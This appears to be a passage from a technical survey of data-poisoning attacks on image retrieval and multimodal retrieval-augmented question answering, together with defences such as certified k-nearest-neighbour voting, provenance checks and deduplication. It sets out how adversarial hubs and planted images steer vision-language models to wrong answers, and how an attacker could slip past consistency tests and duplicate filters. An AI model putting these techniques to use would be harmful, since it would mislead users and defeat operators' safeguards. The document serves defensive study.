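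The attacker collects about 100 typical queries, scales their feature vectors to length one and averages them to get a centre c. The attacker then uses PGD to alter any chosen picture, such as an advertisement, to maximise the cosine similarity between its features and c. This requires the feature extractor but none of the pictures in the collection.

The main test used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 photographs. With changes of up to 16/255 and a feature extractor called ImageBind, one altered picture came first for 21,136 captions on average, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

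That result depends on the queries being text. ImageBind places images and texts in separate regions of feature space, so a photograph and its own caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311. The altered picture reached 0.392 with a typical caption, so it matched better than the correct photograph. When the query is an image, it is much closer to similar images, and an altered picture needs a higher similarity to outrank them.

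Zhang and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species for searches by image, with one reference image per species and 5,724 queries. They also attacked an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector-database company, without access to its exact feature extractor.

| Retriever | Correct bird first, before the attack | Hub first | Hub in top five | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% |
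| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 59.5% | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet-50) | 22.0% | 20.0% | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 44.8% | 66.7% |
| Pinecone's application | 25.4% | 7.5% | 31.7% | not reported |

A single hub rarely ranks first with the better retrievers, but it is among the first five results for most queries. If those five results voted, the hub would have one vote, enough to reverse only a close result. An attacker could plant several hubs near the same centre, and they would probably rank next to each other. However, the collection had only one picture of each species. With 50 pictures per species, many might be closer to the query than any hub, so these figures probably overstate how high a hub would rank in a collection built for voting.

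A hub can also target only captions with similar meanings. When the attacker averaged captions from a single cluster of similar meanings, the hub ranked first for every caption in that cluster and for 8.6% of all captions. An attacker who wants one kind of picture mislabelled would prefer this version, since a reference that appears everywhere is easy to notice.

### Images planted in question-answering systems

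Most recent work on poisoned image collections concerns retrieval-augmented generation. These systems retrieve stored images, often with captions, and pass them to a vision-language model, which answers the user's question.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, plant five image-text pairs in a collection of 481,782 for each question they target. In the simpler version, each pair combines a copy of the user's own picture with text that supports a wrong answer. In the less conspicuous version, an image generator draws a picture that fits the misleading text, and PGD changes it by up to 32/255 to bring the pair close to the question. In tests on 50 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time with copied images and 94% with generated ones.

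The system in those tests retrieved three pairs, so five planted pairs could fill all three places. When it retrieved more than five, the attack with matching images became much less successful, because the results then included genuine pairs. With ten planted pairs, both versions succeeded almost every time at every setting tested. Success depended on how many of the retrieved places the attacker could fill, and the size of the collection gave little protection.

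An attacker may not be able to supply text, for instance if the system writes its own captions. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the false information in the picture. One model plans an edit that would make a wrong answer true, such as changing a bird's colour. An image editor then makes the edit, and another model checks the result. The attacker plants one edited picture per question and needs no access to the retriever. In collections of 30,000 images, the attack produced the wrong answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the system. The six models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when a model had answered a question correctly without any picture, the edited image changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time on average.

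Retrieving three images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. This may be weak evidence against voting, because Liang and colleagues planted the false image in a general collection of everyday photographs. The two extra images probably contained no evidence about the question, so they could hardly outvote the false one.

In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) plant unrelated pictures that look harmless. They choose three for each question and alter them until the retriever ranks them above the useful evidence. An extra term in the loss keeps the system's automatic captions accurate. The attacker needs full access to the retriever's image encoder and the captioning model. The tests counted only questions that the system answered correctly with clean references and incorrectly with no references. On average, the attack made the system answer 77.6% of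 these wrongly. When 25 groups of related questions shared 75 planted pictures, the rate was 51.6%.

In one configuration, the three results for every question included at least one planted picture, no matter how many the attacker had added. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one planted picture and 95.2% with three. The model usually found the genuine evidence as long as some remained.

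The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | What the attacker adds | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | Altered photographs with true names | Whether the service names the right person | Under 10%, with 36 decoys per clean photograph |
| Zhang and colleagues | One altered picture | Its rank in the search results | First for 21,136 of 25,000 captions |
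| Liu and colleagues | Five image-text pairs per question | The generated answer | Attacker's answer in 94% to 98% of cases |
| Liang and colleagues | One edited picture per question | The generated answer | Attacker's answer in 40% to 65% of cases |
| Ju and colleagues | Three altered pictures per question | The generated answer | Wrong answer in 77.6% of eligible cases |

These studies show that an attacker can get planted pictures retrieved, but none of them tested a vote among labelled references. An attack on such a vote requires planted pictures to be retrieved, but that alone is not enough. One persuasive picture may also sway a vision-language model against several others, whereas an equal vote counts it once.

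### Why a consistency test can miss planted references

Suppose an attacker plants five pictures labelled "teapot" around a photograph of a golden retriever, at distances of 0.05 to 0.06. The nearest real reference, a golden retriever, is at 0.20. The defender retrieves five references, then alters the photograph, moving its features by at most 0.02. The gap between the fifth and sixth references is 0.14, far above the 0.04 needed to guarantee that the retrieved set stays the same. Every altered copy retrieves the same five pictures, so set overlap and vote stability are both perfect.

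The test checks whether the answer changes near the query, so it can miss an attack that makes the whole neighbourhood wrong. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence for text systems, has a similar weakness. It can detect some attacks because they make answers unstable, but an attacker who engineers a stable wrong answer could evade it.

Indirect evidence suggests that poisoned results remain stable. Ju and colleagues reworded the questions without changing the query image or the planted ones, and on average 84.4% of the successful attacks still worked. Liu and colleagues tried the same with five rewordings of each question. On one dataset, the success rate fell from 94% to 74% for matching images, but only from 98% to 95% for copied ones. Neither experiment altered the query image, so how well planted references withstand noise or cropping remains untested.

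The full test can detect this attack because it also compares the vote with the classifier's label. If the attacker has changed only the references, the classifier still returns "golden retriever", the altered copies all return "teapot", and the consistency score is zero, so the defender rejects the picture. This blocks a legitimate query, which may be all the attacker wants, but it doesn't let a wrong label through. To get "teapot" accepted, the attacker must also fool the classifier by altering the query.

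The reply fails if the defender replaces the classifier's label with the vote, as Dubey and colleagues do, or relies on vote stability alone. It also fails if the classifier was trained on the poisoned pictures and learned the same mistake from them.

Stronger or more varied alterations could help, since some copies might land outside the planted group. Ju and colleagues tested something similar by retrieving with four wordings of each question and merging the results. The attack's average success rate fell from 77.6% with a single wording to 60.1% with four. But an attacker who expects varied queries can spread the planted references over a wider area, or optimise them for the average over many alterations.

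### A certificate for the vote

The defender can get a guarantee by counting votes instead of altering the query. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove how many poisoned references a k-nearest-neighbour vote can tolerate. Let s_a be the number of votes for the leading label and s_b the number for the runner-up. The leading label wins whatever the attacker does to e references, provided that

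e ≤ ⌈ (s_a − s_b + τ) / 2 ⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and τ is 1 if the leading label would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Here e is the smallest number of changes that turns the clean collection into the poisoned one, and each modified, added or removed reference counts as one change.

The proof uses the observation from the example above with 38 and 12 votes. Changing one reference image can replace at most one member of the retrieved set. After e changes, the leader loses at most e votes and the runner-up gains at most e, so the margin shrinks by at most 2e.

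With 38 votes to 12, the margin is 26 and the formula gives 26/2 − 1 = 12. After 12 changes, the count is at worst 26 to 24. A thirteenth could tie the vote at 25 each, so the result is guaranteed to hold after 13 changes only if ties go to the leader.

The theorem holds however the attacker chooses the changes and however much the pictures are altered. It requires every vote to count equally and a fixed rule for references at the same distance. Dubey and colleagues' difference weighting breaks the first condition, because one reference can count many times as much as another. The feature extractor must also be unpoisoned. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used a hand-designed method that describes the directions of edges in a picture, because an attacker might have tampered with a trained network.

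They evaluated the certificate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000, and also tested a version in which every reference within a fixed distance votes. When an attacker could poison 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, the fixed-distance version's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Those two methods train many classifiers on different parts of the data and combine their votes. One poisoned image can affect several of their classifiers but only one vote among neighbours.

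Part of the advantage came from certifying several test images together. Suppose an attacker who can make three changes to the reference images could fool the vote on a "3" or the vote on an "8", but not both. Certifying each image separately gives no guarantee for either, while certifying them together guarantees that at least one remains correct. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned images. Joint certification works only when the vote counts all references within a fixed distance, because in an ordinary k-nearest-neighbour vote, one planted reference can push correct neighbours out of many test images' neighbour sets.

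Better features increase the margins of the k-nearest-neighbour vote. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, CLIP features improved the vote's certified accuracy by 43.0%, assuming nobody had poisoned CLIP.

### Altered queries and poisoned references together

A realistic attacker might both alter the query and plant references. The following condition is derived here by combining the two separate bounds and does not come from the cited papers.

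Assume a fixed retriever, equal votes and an exact search. The attacker can move the query's features by at most ρ, and e references are poisoned. Let t be the number of retrieved references at risk of dropping out, found by the distance rule given with the test procedure.

1. Start with the original query and the clean collection. Moving the query replaces at most t of the k references.
2. Keep the query at its new position and poison the collection. This replaces at most e more.
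3. In total, the leader loses at most t + e votes and any rival gains at most t + e.

The leading label therefore survives if

vote margin > 2(t + e).

With 38 votes to 12 and t = 5, the condition is 26 > 2(5 + e), which holds for e up to 7. With eight poisoned references, the attacker might force a tie.

The defender normally sees only the submitted query and the current collection, and the attacker may already have changed either one. The argument also works in reverse, so the defender can measure the margin and t on this query and collection. Undoing the attack would then replace at most t + e references. If the condition holds, the clean collection would have given the original query the same label.

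The tighter bound, which applies when the defender knows the labels near the edge of the retrieved set, changes in the same way. The lead over a given rival must exceed *a* + *b* + 2*e*, where *a* is the number of the leader's references that could leave the retrieved set and *b* is the number of the rival's references that could enter it.

The weak point is again ρ, which must cover any movement the attacker can cause. For an ordinary feature extractor, a budget of 4/255 can move the query far enough to put all 50 references at risk, so no margin can satisfy the condition. A vote of 38 to 12 already fails at t = 13, even if no references are poisoned. The condition is useful only with a retriever that provably limits how far the query can move.

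### What cheap uploads do to the guarantee

Both conditions limit the number of poisoned references rather than their share of the collection. A vote of 38 to 12 tolerates 12 changes whether the collection has a thousand pictures or a billion. Even if all 50 neighbours agree, the vote tolerates at most 24 changes when ties go against the leader. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can upload 25 pictures near the query, and uploading 25 pictures takes almost no effort on most websites.

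An attack can still fail when the guarantee no longer holds, because the planted pictures must be closer to the query than enough of the genuine ones. Evtimov and colleagues found that their decoys never landed exactly on target. But once an attacker can place pictures accurately, adding more is easy.

With a larger k, the vote can withstand more changes, up to 2,499 if 5,000 neighbours all agree. Jia and colleagues could use such a large k because their datasets have only ten labels and thousands of pictures for each. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per label. Even if all of them were among the 5,000 neighbours, the vote could withstand fewer than 650 changes, and the distant neighbours would lower accuracy on clean pictures. A larger k also lowered accuracy without an attack in the tests by Jia and colleagues, but certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of poisoned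 images grew.

The defence could also count contributors instead of pictures. If each account had at most one vote among the 50, the theorem's limit would apply to hostile accounts rather than hostile pictures. An attacker would then have to create 25 accounts or recruit 25 people. That is harder than uploading 25 pictures but still quite feasible, and the face-search scheme already relies on many volunteers who each supply a few decoys.

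### Checking where references come from

Provenance records, which show who added each image and when, would let a defender exclude unknown contributors or remove everything a hostile contributor added. There seems to be no published test of such records for a collection of voting images, although a limited search could have missed one.

The closest evidence comes from text. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a way to find planted texts after someone has reported a wrong answer. The system retrieves the texts for that question again and asks a language model whether each one is responsible for the wrong answer. It removes the texts identified as responsible and repeats the search until it has a full set of harmless ones. The same method could remove planted images after an attack, but only once somebody had noticed the error.

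Inspecting each reference alone would miss many planted pictures. The face decoys are correctly named, and the captions in Ju and colleagues' tests mostly remained accurate. A forgery detector blocked only 3.89% of the pictures that Liang and colleagues edited, and a check of the pictures' automatically written captions blocked 22.78%. Ju and colleagues recommend checking whether retrieved evidence is relevant to the query. In the dog example, a reviewer would question the five teapots retrieved for a photograph of a golden retriever.

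A second retriever could automate part of this check. When Ju and colleagues tested their planted pictures on a retriever they had not attacked, the pictures reached the first three results for only 3% of questions. Hubs that Zhang and colleagues built on three other networks came first for about 76% of captions with ImageBind and the ViT version of OpenCLIP, which share much of their design, but for at most 0.2% with AudioCLIP and the ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP. The second retriever therefore needs a different design, but an attacker who knows both can optimise for both.

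### Removing duplicates and cleaning the pictures

Removing duplicates takes little computation, but it stops only careless attackers. Liu and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash of every image, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and deleted images with matching codes. This reduced the five copied images to one. Planted pairs then took up only a third of the retrieved places instead of all of them, and the success rate fell from 98% to 54% on one dataset and from 96% to 78% on another. The version of the attack that altered each image individually was unaffected, because no two files were identical. Changing one pixel in each copy would also evade the check. Software that recognises near-identical pictures would detect those copies, but not decoys made from photographs of different people.

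The defender can also look for hubs, which are references that appear in the results of too many searches. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that uses a bank of typical queries to find hubs and lower their scores. A general hub came first for 85.1% of captions without the method and for none with it. Hubs aimed at one cluster of captions still came first for 95.3% of their targets, because few queries in the bank resembled those captions. The defender also has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a picture, or new hubs will go unnoticed until the next update.

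Cleaning the stored images takes more computing time. Liu and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw all 335,135 pictures in one collection without the adversarial changes. This took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics cards. The success rate of the attack with altered images fell by 66 percentage points, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 82% to 70%. The success rate of the attack with copied images, which contain no adversarial changes, fell by only four points.

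A retriever trained on attacked images, such as the FARE-trained CLIP, should make it harder to plant altered references, because references pass through the same feature extractor as queries. It can't help against unaltered photographs with false labels.

### Keeping separate collections

A defender could divide the references by source, for example into a curated set, a licensed set and a set of user uploads. Each set would vote separately, and the defender would accept a label only if at least two sets agreed. An attacker who can write only to the user uploads could then fill that set with teapots without changing the outcome, provided the other two agree. This protection doesn't depend on how many pictures the attacker adds, so it is better suited than the certificate for a single vote when uploading many pictures is easy. It follows from counting the votes, and no experiment described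 here has tested it on images.

The sources have to be independent. Three scraped collections may all contain the same planted picture, and splitting one collection at random leaves every part open to the same attacker. Separate collections that share a retriever also give little protection against an altered query, because the retriever maps the query to the same wrong region in all of them.

The simplest arrangement is a single curated collection that no outsider can change. With the newer features that Geirhos and colleagues used, the ImageNet training set is enough for an accurate vote on clean images. A defender therefore no longer has to accept pictures from strangers for labels that a curated set covers well.
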